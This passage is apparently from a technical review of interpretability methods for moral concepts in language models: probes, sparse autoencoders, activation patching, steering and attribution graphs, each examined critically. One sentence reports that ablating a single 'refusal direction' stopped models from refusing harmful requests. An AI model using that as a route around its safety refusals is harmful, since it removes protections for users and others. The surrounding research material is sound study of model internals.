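|*x* − reconstruction|² + λ × [*f*₁(*x*) + *f*₂(*x*) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*)]

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

The penalty also affects which concepts become features. Suppose an SAE has three directions of length 1: (1, 0) for danger, (0, 1) for secrecy and (0.6, 0.8) for secrets that put someone at risk. It could rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly from 1.2 units of danger and 1.6 of secrecy, with a penalty of 2.8λ, or from 2 units of the third feature alone, with a penalty of 2λ. Training favours the second solution because its penalty is smaller. An auditor who then checked the secrecy feature on the patient's message would find a strength of zero, even though the patient asked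 for secrecy.

Features have no labels, so researchers must work out what each one responds to. Yu and colleagues selected the features whose directions had the highest cosine similarity to a moral-foundation direction. For each candidate, they searched 50,000 web documents for the passages that activated it most strongly, had GPT-5.1 summarise those passages, and had people check the summaries. They found features with clear links to particular foundations, but treated the results of steering (adding such directions while the model runs) as the main evidence that a feature is morally relevant.

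### The geometry of six moral foundations

A model could detect that a text is about morality without distinguishing betrayal from cruelty. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested this on three open models from the research institute Ai2. Two are versions of OLMo-2, with 1.5 and 7.3 billion weights. The third is OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. None of the three has had the extra training needed to make it an assistant.

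The study covers six foundations, the usual five plus liberty, a later addition to the theory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated pairs of sentences from hand-written examples. In each pair, one sentence involved a foundation and the other was neutral but similar in length, structure and topic. For every foundation and layer, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on 32 pairs and tested it on different pairs.

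Every probe reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer, but the test sets were tiny. Even 16 correct answers out of 16 are compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. In the smaller OLMo-2, accuracy was at least 94% in the first layer, where the model has done little to combine words into a judgement, so vocabulary may explain much of the probes' accuracy.

The study therefore relies mainly on the angles between the probes' directions. Cosines near 1 between all six directions would mean that the model has a single detector for moral content, while cosines near 0 would mean that its representations of the foundations have nothing in common. In a middle layer of the smaller OLMo-2, the average cosine was 0.26, so the foundations had distinct directions with a shared component.

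That component might have come from the method, because each moral probe separates a morally loaded sentence from a neutral one. Reblitz-Richardson therefore repeated the procedure with six non-moral concepts: sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013. When the non-moral probes all used the same pool of neutral sentences instead of matched ones, the average rose to 0.53, twice the average for the moral probes, because every probe learned partly to recognise the pool.

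This is good evidence that the shared component is more than a by-product of the neutral sentences, but weaker evidence that it is specifically moral. Reblitz-Richardson ran the comparison only on the smaller OLMo-2 and acknowledges that the component could reflect emotional charge. The choice of concepts also favours a large gap, because cruelty, cheating and betrayal are all ways of behaving badly, while non-moral concepts like tense and topic have little to do with each other. Using six related non-moral concepts, such as kinds of illness, would be a harder test.

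The small training sets limit the precision of the directions too. Each probe has 2,049 parameters but was trained on only 64 sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on random resamples of the pairs, the new directions had an average cosine of about 0.8 with the original ones in the later layers, and often less in the early ones. The directions also depend on the method, since differences of means gave directions that had a cosine of about 0.7 with the probes' directions and a larger shared component.

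Because Claude wrote the sentences, the probes may also have picked up its characteristic way of expressing each foundation. Reblitz-Richardson checked this on the larger OLMo-2 with 30 human-written vignettes. The directions from the vignettes also had positive cosines with each other, but they were all computed against the same neutral baseline, a setup that had produced a cosine of 0.53 without any moral content. For each foundation, the direction from the vignettes was only weakly aligned with the one from Claude's sentences, with cosines from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty.

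### Groups and conflicts among the foundations

Moral Foundations Theory classifies care, fairness and liberty as "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as "binding" foundations, which hold groups together. If the models' internal representations matched the theory, directions for foundations of the same type should be more alike than directions for foundations of different types.

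Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this, but the test could not have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, *p* < 0.05. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the *p*-value would have been 1/10 even if the theory's grouping had fitted best. In the smaller OLMo-2, the *p*-values were between 0.40 and 0.80, and the theory's grouping never ranked above fourth of the ten.

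The study instead emphasises that care and sanctity fell into the same cluster in 10 of 16 layers. This pairing seems fragile, because the two are never each other's closest neighbours in the three layers for which the paper prints all the cosines. In the larger OLMo-2, clustering the activations without labels produced groups that barely matched the foundations. Probes trained on labels can detect the foundations, but these activations differ mainly in other ways.

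The clinic case involves a conflict between foundations, and the study examined conflicts too. Claude generated 20 short dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony, which sets care against authority. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each pair to distinguish the dilemmas from matched neutral sentences. The two foundation directions define a plane, and the measure of overlap is

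*S* = squared length of the part of the dilemma direction that lies in this plane

The dilemma direction has length 1, so *S* is 1 if that direction is entirely a mixture of the two foundation directions and 0 if it is unrelated to them. At each pair's best layer, *S* averaged 0.118, compared with 0.044 for planes made from foundations that were not in the dilemma. Choosing the best layer inflates these averages, which fell to 0.091 and 0.039 when taken over all layers. The dilemma directions resembled their own foundations more than others, but on average roughly 90% of each direction lay outside the plane of its two foundations.

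Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the remainder represents the conflict itself, but two more mundane explanations could account for much of it. The paper attributes part of the remainder to a difference in style, since the dilemmas are small stories and the foundation sentences are plain statements. Each dilemma probe also had only 16 training pairs, and any random error in its direction would add to the remainder, because in 2,048 dimensions nearly all such error falls outside any given plane. The two foundations contributed about equally to the part inside the plane, which Reblitz-Richardson takes as a sign that the model represents a conflict before resolving it. But the experiment never asked the models for a verdict, so it had no resolved cases for comparison.

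An auditor would also have trouble applying such probes, trained on short sentences, to a patient's message. On the dilemma stories, the foundation directions still scored the moral text higher than its neutral counterpart in more than 90% of pairs. However, the scores shifted overall, so the cut-off learned from plain statements no longer worked. The probes for authority and loyalty classified stories at close to chance. The auditor could use a probe to compare two versions of the message, but would have to recalibrate it on similar messages before treating any particular score as an alarm.

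### Describing neurons automatically

Another approach is to describe the neurons a model already has. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced a way to automate this. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2, an older model, and proposed a short explanation of the neuron. A language model then used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly.

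Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) developed the method at Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for examining AI systems, and described it in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each neuron, the system collects the passages that activate it most, and a model trained for the purpose writes several candidate descriptions. A simulator predicts the neuron's activations from each candidate, and the system keeps the one that predicts them best. Choi and colleagues claim that the descriptions are similar in quality to a human expert's on automated measures.

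SAEs for just two small Google models have tens of millions of features, according to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), so it is hard to avoid automating the descriptions. But a description can score well without being precise. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but could still earn a high correlation. In the clinic, the description "harm" might similarly leave out that a neuron responds only to harm in legal documents.

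Neurons with several unrelated meanings are also hard to describe in a single phrase. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks an initial description into simple parts, groups those parts into separate meanings, and revises each meaning against the neuron's recorded activations.

### Where ethics ranks among the active neurons

Dasdan and colleagues used Transluce's descriptions to examine the same Llama model on four sets of moral prompts, 54 in total. One set has 17 dilemmas, policy questions and questions about ethics itself, and another has six role-playing scenarios. The other two sets are trolley problems with five lives at stake against one. One has 15 prompts that vary the mechanism, from a lever to a military order, and the other has 16 that vary who the people are.

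For each prompt, Transluce's interface lists tens of thousands of neurons. It ranks each neuron by its activation relative to an extreme value for that neuron, so that neurons with generally high activations do not always come first. Dasdan and colleagues labelled a neuron as ethical if its description contained a word from a fixed list, such as "moral", "duty", "harm", "safety" or "fair". They excluded 88 neurons whose descriptions used these words in an unrelated sense. The list has no entry for confidentiality, privacy, trust or promises, so a neuron described as "keeping secrets" would not count as ethical in the clinic case, although it could represent one side of the conflict.

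In each battery, about 5% of the listed neurons had an ethical label. The researchers had no non-moral prompts for comparison, so it is unclear whether this share is high. The rankings varied more between batteries. The highest-ranked ethical neuron had a median position of 3 in both trolley batteries and 9 in the other two. About two of the top ten neurons in a trolley prompt had an ethical label, roughly four times the share in the whole list.

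Much of this difference depends on one neuron, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism and choices about saving people. It was in the top ten for all 31 trolley prompts. When Dasdan and colleagues removed its ethical label, the median positions in the trolley batteries changed from 3 to 6 and 7, and ethical neurons were only about twice as common in the top ten as in the whole list. Chance variation is another concern because the study kept only one run per prompt for the neuron lists. Two prompts in different batteries differed only in spacing, but their first ethical neurons were in positions 4 and 2, and they shared only six of their top ten neurons.

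Moral vocabulary in the prompt does not explain the rankings. The trolley prompts contain almost no words from the list. A request to rank Haidt's moral foundations contains many, but its first ethical neuron was in position 78. Dasdan and colleagues conjecture that ethical neurons rank higher when the model faces a concrete choice about harm to identifiable people. One exception in their data is a question about the role of the United States in the world, which had an ethical neuron in position 2.

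They make no causal claim about this because they did not intervene on any activations. A neuron's description covers what activates it, which may differ from how it affects the output. The interface also scores each neuron on the prompt and the reply together, so a high-ranking ethical neuron may be responding to moral language that the model itself wrote.

The neuron lists and the replies that the researchers analysed also came from separate runs. Of the 31 trolley replies, 19 recommended intervening, one recommended against it and 11 made no clear recommendation. Because the runs were separate, the researchers cannot connect these differences to the neurons or identify a consideration that was active inside the model but missing from its reply.

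### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

The main objection to all these methods is that a model may not use the information that an auditor can read. Information from an early layer can stay in the residual stream to the end even if no later layer uses it. A probe might detect the patient's request for secrecy with perfect accuracy at every layer even though the assistant's decision depends only on the phrase "harm myself". A linear probe can also miss a concept that the model represents in a form that no single direction captures.

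A common reply is a control task, in which the auditor trains the same kind of probe on meaningless labels, such as "moral" for all sentences about nurses or trains and "neutral" for all sentences about teachers or boats. The probe can succeed only by learning which words received which label. If it does almost as well as the real probe, the real probe's high accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents morality. Reblitz-Richardson instead tested probes on the smaller OLMo-2 at different stages of its training. Before training, when the model's weights were random, the probes were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. After 5,000 training steps, they were right 97% of the time, so they were reading something the model had learned.

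Matched neutral texts address a different problem. If every dangerous message in the training set is long and every harmless one is short, a danger probe may only measure length. The jump from 0.013 to 0.53 in Reblitz-Richardson's non-moral comparison shows how much poorly chosen neutral sentences can distort a result. For the clinic, the auditor would need pairs that differ in danger but match in topic, tone and length, including messages in which a patient says he no longer wants to harm himself.

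Control tasks and matched texts can establish what information a probe is reading, but only an intervention can test whether the model uses that information. Descriptions of features need the same kind of test. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced a score based on how changing a feature affects the output, and found that the score could explain features that other methods missed. In a preliminary intervention on the larger OLMo-2, Reblitz-Richardson removed a foundation's direction from the residual stream, which disrupted the model's continuations for that foundation more than those for the others. The study did not repeat the test with random directions, so it does not show how much of the disruption would have followed from removing any direction.

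## Testing moral concepts by intervening on them

A probe may detect the patient's danger equally well in two assistants, even if one uses this information to decide whether to alert the staff and the other reacts only to the phrase "harm myself". If the auditor erases the information while each model processes the message, the first assistant will now keep the secret, but the second will still alert the staff.

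The best argument for intervening is that an auditor can directly find out what a verdict depends on only by changing something and seeing whether the verdict changes. Rewriting the patient's message does this too, but each rewrite changes the words and everything the model computes from them. Inside the model, the auditor can leave the message alone and change one vector. They can also repeat exactly the same computation with that vector as the only difference, which no psychologist can do with a nurse. Any change in the probabilities of "alert" and "keep" must then come from the intervention.

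### Total, direct and indirect effects

Researchers often describe these experiments in terms of causal mediation, a method for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular intermediate step. For example, it can estimate how much of a drug's effect on strokes comes from lowering blood pressure. For the clinic's assistant, the cause is the danger in the message, the outcome is the verdict, and the intermediate step is some part of the model's activations.

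The auditor needs two messages that differ in danger and in as little else as possible, such as "I am going to harm myself tonight" and "I am going to calm myself tonight". They also need a number for the verdict. A convenient one is the logit of "alert" minus the logit of "keep", where a logit is the raw score a model gives each token before it computes probabilities. When the difference is zero, the two words are equally likely, and each extra point multiplies the odds of "alert" over "keep" by about 2.7.

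Suppose the auditor suspects that the output of one attention block at the final token carries the danger. They can combine either message with the block's output from either message. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Message | Block's output comes from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "harm" | "harm" | 3.0 |
| "calm" | "calm" | −1.0 |
| "calm" | "harm" | 2.0 |
| "harm" | "calm" | 0.5 |

The total effect of the danger is the difference between the two ordinary runs:

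total effect = 3.0 − (−1.0) = 4.0

The indirect effect is the part that passes through the block. To measure it, the auditor keeps the "calm" message and changes only the block's output:

indirect effect = 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3.0

The direct effect is the part that bypasses the block. Here the auditor changes the message and holds the block's output at its "calm" value:

direct effect = 0.5 − (−1.0) = 1.5

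These two parts add up to 4.5, more than the total of 4.0, because the routes overlap. Information about danger has less effect through one route when the other already carries it. The parts would add up to the total only if each route had the same effect regardless of what the other carried.

### Activation patching step by step

The third row of the table comes from activation patching, which replaces some of the activations in one run of a model with those from another run. The method has four steps.

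1. In the clean run, the auditor gives the model the original "harm" message, saves its activations and records the score, 3.0.
2. In the changed run, the model processes the "calm" message and the score is −1.0. The two messages should have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other.
3. The auditor runs the "calm" message again. When the model reaches the chosen block, the program overwrites the block's output at the final token with the saved output from the clean run. The later layers continue as usual, and the patched score is 2.0.
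4. The auditor calculates how much of the original difference the swap restored:

recovery = (patched − changed) / (clean − changed) = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 0.75

The recovery score is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. It is 0 if the swap changed nothing and 1 if the swap completely restored the clean verdict. The score depends on how the auditor measures the verdict. If "alert" and "keep" are the only possible answers, the three logit differences correspond to probabilities of 0.95, 0.27 and 0.88 for "alert". Measured in probabilities, the same swap has a recovery score of about 0.9.

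Repeating the swap for every layer and token produces a map of where the relevant information is, but parts of this map are trivial if the auditor swaps the whole residual stream instead of one block's output. Before the first layer, a swap at the word "harm" always has a recovery score of 1, because the two inputs differ only at that word. After the last layer, a swap at the final token also scores 1, because the verdict depends only on the residual stream at that token. Swapping the residual stream shows where the information is at a given depth, but the auditor has to swap the outputs of individual blocks to find out which block put it there.

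### Steering and ablation

Steering needs no second message. The auditor adds a direction *v* to the activation *x* while the model runs:

*x*′ = *x* + α*v*

A positive α strengthens the concept, a negative α weakens it, and a larger magnitude moves the activation further. If the auditor adds the danger direction to the activation for a harmless message and the assistant then alerts the staff, the auditor has shown that moving the activation in that direction can produce an alert.

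The direction that detects a concept best may be a poor choice for steering. In the earlier example with two numbers per activation, steering along the best probe's direction, (1, −1), would also lower the second number, even though the presence of danger doesn't lower it. Steering along the difference of means, (2, 0), would change only the first number.

Ablation removes something. The auditor can set a block's output to zero, replace it with its average over many texts, or take out a single direction. If *v* has length 1, the last of these is

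*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *v*)*v*

For example, ablating the direction (1, 0) from the activation (3, 1) leaves (0, 1). Ablation can cause damage well beyond the target concept. When Chandna and colleagues set activations to zero in 2025 to find the components that encode social bias, the model's performance on other tasks also fell.

Inserting a component's clean output into the changed run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the verdict. Removing the component from the clean run, or replacing its output with that from the changed run, tests whether it is necessary. In the table, the first swap restored 3.0 of the 4.0 points and the opposite swap, in the last row, removed 2.5, so the block is mostly sufficient and somewhat less necessary.

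The two tests can give opposite results. If two attention heads both carry information about the danger and either is enough to trigger an alert, each is sufficient but not necessary. Removing one leaves the verdict unchanged, so an auditor who tried only ablation might wrongly dismiss both. Conversely, the model may have a component that registers the request for a one-word answer. This component is necessary because the model gives no verdict without it, but inserting its clean output into the "calm" run changes nothing, since both messages contain the same request.

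In 2024 Arditi and colleagues, whose work Reblitz-Richardson cites as a precedent, found a single direction for refusal in models trained as assistants, and it passed both tests. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

### The Knobe effect before and after finetuning

Activation patching can also swap activations between two versions of a model instead of between two messages. This can show what changes when developers finetune a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant.

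One study used this method on a well-known asymmetry in human judgement. The philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme without caring how it affects the environment. When the chairman knows the programme will harm the environment, most people say he harmed it intentionally, but when he knows it will help, most say he did not help intentionally. The same asymmetry could affect how an assistant describes a nurse who breaks a confidence knowing she will lose the patient's trust.

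Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for this effect in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used 80 short scenarios, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one harmful scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing but not caring that it will kill babies. The model rates from 0 to 10 how intentionally he caused the deaths. They collected 283 ratings per scenario from the pretrained and finetuned versions of each model, varying the randomness of the output. The gap in the table below is the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for helpful ones.

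| Model | Gap before finetuning | Harmful, finetuned | Helpful, finetuned | Gap after finetuning | Smallest gap after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

In an earlier study, 22 people rated 20 of the same scenarios, and their gap was 3.15. Finetuning also widened the gap in the three other models that Raimondi and colleagues tested. In the largest, Gemma-2-27B, it rose from 0.39 to 6.07.

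However, the pretrained models may not have been able to do the task. Their average ratings were all between 3.5 and 5.6, and a model that produced random numbers would also average about 5 and show no gap. Finetuning may have introduced the asymmetry, as the researchers conclude, or it may have trained the models to answer the question and so revealed an asymmetry they had already learned from human writing. The researchers also suggest that finetuning amplifies asymmetries latent in the pretrained models.

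To locate the effect, they averaged the residual stream at the final token separately for the harmful and helpful scenarios, then subtracted one average from the other. The differences were large in the middle and later layers of the finetuned models but small in every layer of the pretrained ones. Yu and colleagues point out that residual stream vectors get much longer in later layers, which can inflate raw differences there. This may explain part of the pattern, but it would not explain the contrast between the finetuned and pretrained models.

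Raimondi and colleagues then ran a patching experiment. For each layer in turn, they replaced the finetuned model's residual stream with the pretrained model's on the same scenario, then let the remaining finetuned layers finish the computation. In each model, the patch reduced the gap to nearly zero at one or more layers. They conclude that the bias is localised in specific layers and that patching a single layer can remove it.

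The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. The residual stream at layer 15 contains the combined output of all the layers up to that point, so replacing it is equivalent to running the first 15 layers of the pretrained model and the rest of the finetuned one. A patch after the last layer would undo almost all of the finetuning, so a small gap there would be unsurprising. An early patch that closes the gap is more interesting. For a later check of general ability, the researchers chose layers with a small gap after patching: layer 11 of 32 in Llama, 15 of 32 in Mistral and 19 of 42 in Gemma. More than half of each network was still finetuned, which suggests that the later finetuned layers cannot produce the effect without finetuning in the earlier ones. It does not show that any single layer contains the effect. Testing that would require swapping only what one layer adds to the residual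 stream.

A gap of zero is also ambiguous, because the researchers report the gap after patching but not the two average ratings. The gap would be zero if the patched model judged harmful and helpful side effects by the same standard, but also if it answered 5 to everything. In Llama and Gemma, the smallest gap after patching was below the pretrained model's, so the patch did more than restore the earlier behaviour.

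Raimondi and colleagues checked general ability on four standard tests and describe the losses as minor, at around 1%, but this is an average in which gains offset losses. Mistral's accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 55.9% to 46.1%, while its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 53.4% to 59.3%. Both scores moved most of the way back to the pretrained model's, 42.6% and 59.5%. In Mistral at least, the patch seems to have undone much of the finetuning along with the moral asymmetry.

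### Directions for five moral foundations

Steering allows a more specific test, because the auditor can push the model's activations along the direction for one moral concept and look for a matching change in its answers. Alejandro Tlaie's *Exploring and Steering the Moral Compass of Large Language Models* was an early attempt in 2024. Yu and colleagues have since run this kind of test on a larger scale, using seven pretrained models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and the finetuned version of each.

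The researchers started from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a set of one-sentence scenes that psychologists use in experiments. In one scene about care, a girl laughs at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. GPT-5-mini wrote more scenes in the same style, bringing the total to about 200 for each moral foundation, and experts reviewed them. The researchers also asked 39 people to rate how wrong the actions were on a five-point scale. The original scenes averaged 3.45 and the new ones 3.31, a difference within the range they had defined as negligible, so the new scenes were about as serious as the old ones. The ratings did not measure whether a scene meant to show betrayal was really about betrayal, so the researchers relied on the experts' review for that.

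The researchers used these scenes to compute a difference of means for each foundation at each layer, with scenes that break only a social convention as the comparison. They then tested the resulting directions on the Reddit posts that people had labelled. One of their measures, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen post about the foundation scores higher along its direction than a randomly chosen post from the comparison group. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

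The directions carried over to the posts only weakly. Qwen2.5-7B, the best of the seven pretrained models, had an average AUC of 0.661 over the five foundations. Across the seven models, the median AUC ranged from 0.562 for loyalty to 0.611 for authority. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers used the layer that separated the posts best. In some models, a direction pointed the wrong way. In the last layers of the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, for example, posts about fairness scored lower on the fairness direction than the comparison posts did, and the same happened with sanctity.

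The 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 separated the posts less well than the 7-billion-parameter version, and their directions often reversed in the middle layers. Finetuning strengthened the separation in Llama and Mistral but often weakened it in Qwen2.5.

### Features behind the directions

For four of the models, Yu and colleagues also examined the ten SAE features closest to each foundation's direction at every fourth layer. In the finetuned Llama-3.1-8B, features near the care direction included one for graphic descriptions of suffering and others for tragedies and atrocities. Those near the authority direction included features for mandatory guidelines and for hierarchies of job roles.

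Five annotators checked the labels that GPT-5.1 had assigned and corrected about 8% of them, but some labels are still doubtful. One feature labelled as authority responds to mentions of assistants, and its sample text is about an assistant professor. A feature labelled as fairness responds to the grading of evidence in medical studies. The paper's text also describes feature 90260 in layer 19 as a care feature for emotional distress, while its table lists it under authority, for organisational management. The researchers could not confidently assign any feature to loyalty, which they attribute to their limited sample of documents.

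The steering experiment does not rely on these labels, because it combines the ten closest features whether or not their labels fit the foundation. A successful result would show that the combined direction affects the answers, but not that any single feature's label is correct.

### Dose and response

The researchers measured the effect of steering with a questionnaire in which the model rates statements about the foundations from 1 to 5. Rather than sampling an answer, they calculated the expected rating from the model's probability for each number:

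rating = 1 × *p*(1) + 2 × *p*(2) + 3 × *p*(3) + 4 × *p*(4) + 5 × *p*(5)

Averaging the ratings, weighted by their probabilities, detects shifts too small to change the most likely answer. If steering moves 10% of the total probability from a rating of 3 to a rating of 4, the average rises by 0.1.

The size of the push needs a common scale because typical activations in one model can be far longer than in another. Yu and colleagues therefore divide α by the average length of an activation at that layer, measured on 10,000 web documents:

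ρ = α / average length

The tested values of ρ ranged from −0.2 to +0.2, so the largest push was a fifth of the length of a typical activation. Reblitz-Richardson's study shows how much adjusting for the scale of the activations can matter. The moral probes on the smaller OLMo-2 seemed about 2.3 times as robust to random noise as those on OLMoE, but the ratio fell to about 1.2 after this adjustment.

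For each foundation, Yu and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change in rating at different strengths α. In the finetuned Llama-3.1-8B, the slopes per unit of α were 0.239 for care, 0.191 for fairness, 0.187 for sanctity, 0.081 for loyalty and 0.041 for authority. If a typical activation has a length of 10, the largest push is α = 2, which would raise the care rating by about 0.48 points and the authority rating by about 0.08.

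They suggest that training a model to follow instructions merges authority and loyalty with ordinary social norms, so subtracting the social-convention scenes removes much of what would make these directions effective. In support, they report that the combined SAE features had steeper slopes than the original directions in 17 of 20 comparisons, including those for authority and loyalty in this Llama model. But the features also disrupted the model more, lowering its MMLU score by 3.4 percentage points at ρ = −0.2, compared with 0.6 for the original direction. Some of the extra steepness may therefore come from this disruption rather than from better access to a moral concept.

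### How much the steering results show

Steering worked in at least one layer for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. A layer counted if it had a positive slope, a good fit to a straight line and a *p*-value of at most 0.05. The researchers then used the same questionnaire answers that they report to choose the layer with the steepest slope.

This standard is easier to meet than it looks. A small push in almost any direction changes a model's output roughly in proportion to the size of the push, so a good straight-line fit is expected. A random direction would also have a positive slope about half the time, and researchers can choose from dozens of layers in every model. Yu and colleagues compared the alignment of SAE features with a random baseline, but they do not report steering with random directions or how steering towards care changed the ratings for the other four foundations.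 If steering towards care raised all of them, the direction might represent moral seriousness or agreement with questionnaire statements.

Their strongest evidence comes from a further experiment that avoids part of this problem. They built a direction from authority to care, chose a layer using the moral questionnaire, and kept that layer when the model answered a different questionnaire about general values. According to moral psychology, a push towards care should raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. The researchers checked these four values and two summary scores in each of the 14 models. Each of the six outcomes changed as predicted in 10 or 11 models. If the models were independent and the direction had no systematic effect, a given outcome would change as predicted in at least 11 of the 14 models only about 3% of the time. However, the models are related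 and the summary scores repeat information from the individual values, so the evidence is weaker than the total of 64 correct predictions out of 84 would suggest.

The results also varied greatly between models. In four of the 14 models, all six value outcomes moved as predicted, and the answer to a question about political ideology moved in the predicted liberal direction. The ideology answer did not move that way in any other model, and in the pretrained Mistral-7B none of the seven outcomes moved as predicted. Most effects were small. The largest predicted shift was for conformity in the finetuned Llama-3.1-8B, with a slope of −1.205 per unit of ρ, but the strongest push would lower that rating by only about 0.24 points on a six-point scale.

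Steering caused little loss of general ability within the tested range. With the foundation directions, none of the 11 models tested lost more than 2.25 percentage points on MMLU, and nine lost less than one point. At twice the maximum strength, the worst loss was 5.2 points. The result for the finetuned Qwen3-30B means very little, because the model scored 26.45% before any steering, on a test where guessing gives 25%, and so had almost no measured ability to lose. The two combinations that failed the steering criteria were this same model with care and with authority.

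A more serious limitation for the clinic is that the model only filled in questionnaires. An assistant that rates care slightly higher after steering might still keep the patient's secret, just as the models in the kidney study judged a patient responsible but that judgment did not determine who received the organ. To test the verdict, the auditor would have to steer the assistant while it processes the patient's message and measure how much the probability of an alert changes. Repeating the test with random directions of the same length would show whether the effect is specific to care.

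### Whether the foundations are organised as in people

Yu and colleagues claim that models distinguish the moral foundations much as people do, but neither they nor Reblitz-Richardson found the theory's individualizing and binding groups. In 12 of the 14 models Yu and colleagues tested, fairness was closer to authority, a binding foundation, than to care, the other individualizing foundation, and sanctity was far from the other foundations. Loyalty and authority, both binding, were close together in all 14.

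Yu and colleagues reply that the human grouping varies between cultures, so a model without it could still resemble people. This is a reasonable defence of the models, but it weakens the claim that their structure is human-like. If fairness can be close to care in one population and close to authority in another, either result could count as a match. The claim would be easier to test if the researchers chose a population and specified its grouping in advance.

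The remaining disagreement concerns care and sanctity. Yu and colleagues found that each was relatively isolated, whereas Reblitz-Richardson's clustering often put them together. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Reblitz-Richardson | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three pretrained, up to 7.3 billion weights | Seven pretrained and seven finetuned, 7 to 70 billion |
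| Foundations | Six, including liberty | Five |
| Activation | Average over all tokens | Last token |
| Direction | Trained probe, moral against matched neutral sentences | Difference of means, one foundation against another |
| Measure of similarity | Cosine between directions | Separation of Reddit posts about two foundations |

Finetuning and size are unlikely to be the main reasons. Sanctity was isolated in most of the pretrained models Yu and colleagues tested, some of which are about as large as the larger OLMo-2. The measure of similarity is a more likely reason. A cosine compares two directions, while Yu and colleagues measured how well a direction from short scenes separates real posts. If the direction transfers poorly to Reddit, two foundations can seem close on this second measure even if the model represents them differently. Loyalty and authority may be an example, since loyalty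 was also the hardest foundation to separate from the comparison posts. The comparison texts could matter too, because comparing foundations with each other cancels what they share, while comparing each with neutral sentences keeps it.

The conflict may also be smaller than the clustering suggests. In layer 7 of the smaller OLMo-2, loyalty and authority have the highest cosine of any pair, at 0.33, and fairness is closer to authority (0.29) than to care (0.26). Care and sanctity have the lowest average cosines with the other foundations, at 0.23 and 0.24. This pattern resembles the one that Yu and colleagues found. Clustering must put every foundation in a group, so two that have little in common with the rest can be grouped together without being especially similar. The differences between these cosines are small for directions estimated from 32 pairs of sentences, and they come from one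 layer of one model. Applying both measures of similarity to the same model and texts would show whether the studies' findings about the models conflict or differ only because similarity was measured differently.

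## Following one answer through the model with open tools

Patching and steering test a component or concept the auditor has already chosen. If the clinic's assistant answers "alert", the auditor may prefer to work backwards from that word to whatever produced it. An attribution graph is a diagram for doing this. It shows the features that were active on one prompt, with estimates of how strongly each affected the others and the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the main open tool. Its authors work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

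### Replacing the MLP blocks

MLP blocks are the hardest part of a transformer to trace. Their neurons mix unrelated concepts, and their output is not proportional to their input, so nobody can simply divide it among its causes. The method therefore replaces each block with a transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder relies on a few active features, but it uses them to predict an MLP block's output *y* from the block's input *x*:

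*a* = JumpReLU(*E* *x*),  *ŷ* = *D* *a*

*E* contains the weights the features use to read the input, *a* lists the features' strengths, and *D* contains the vectors they write. JumpReLU keeps numbers above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training penalises errors and active features, as for a sparse autoencoder.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. This shortens the paths through the graph. In one comparison, paths from prompt to answer averaged 2.3 steps, against 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The separate transcoders had produced long chains of "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model does build up the concept over several layers, the graph omits those steps.

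The substitute is only a rough copy. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test excluded the easiest tokens by using only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

To study a single message, the program builds a closer copy. It runs the original model and records the attention patterns, which determine how much each head takes from each earlier token. It holds these patterns fixed, along with the factors that rescale the vectors. At each layer, it also adds the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. The copy gives exactly the same output as the original on this message, but it may reach it by different steps.

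### Building and pruning the graph

The graph has four kinds of nodes: the prompt's tokens, the active features, error nodes for the corrections just described, and the likely output tokens. An edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the weight

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*)

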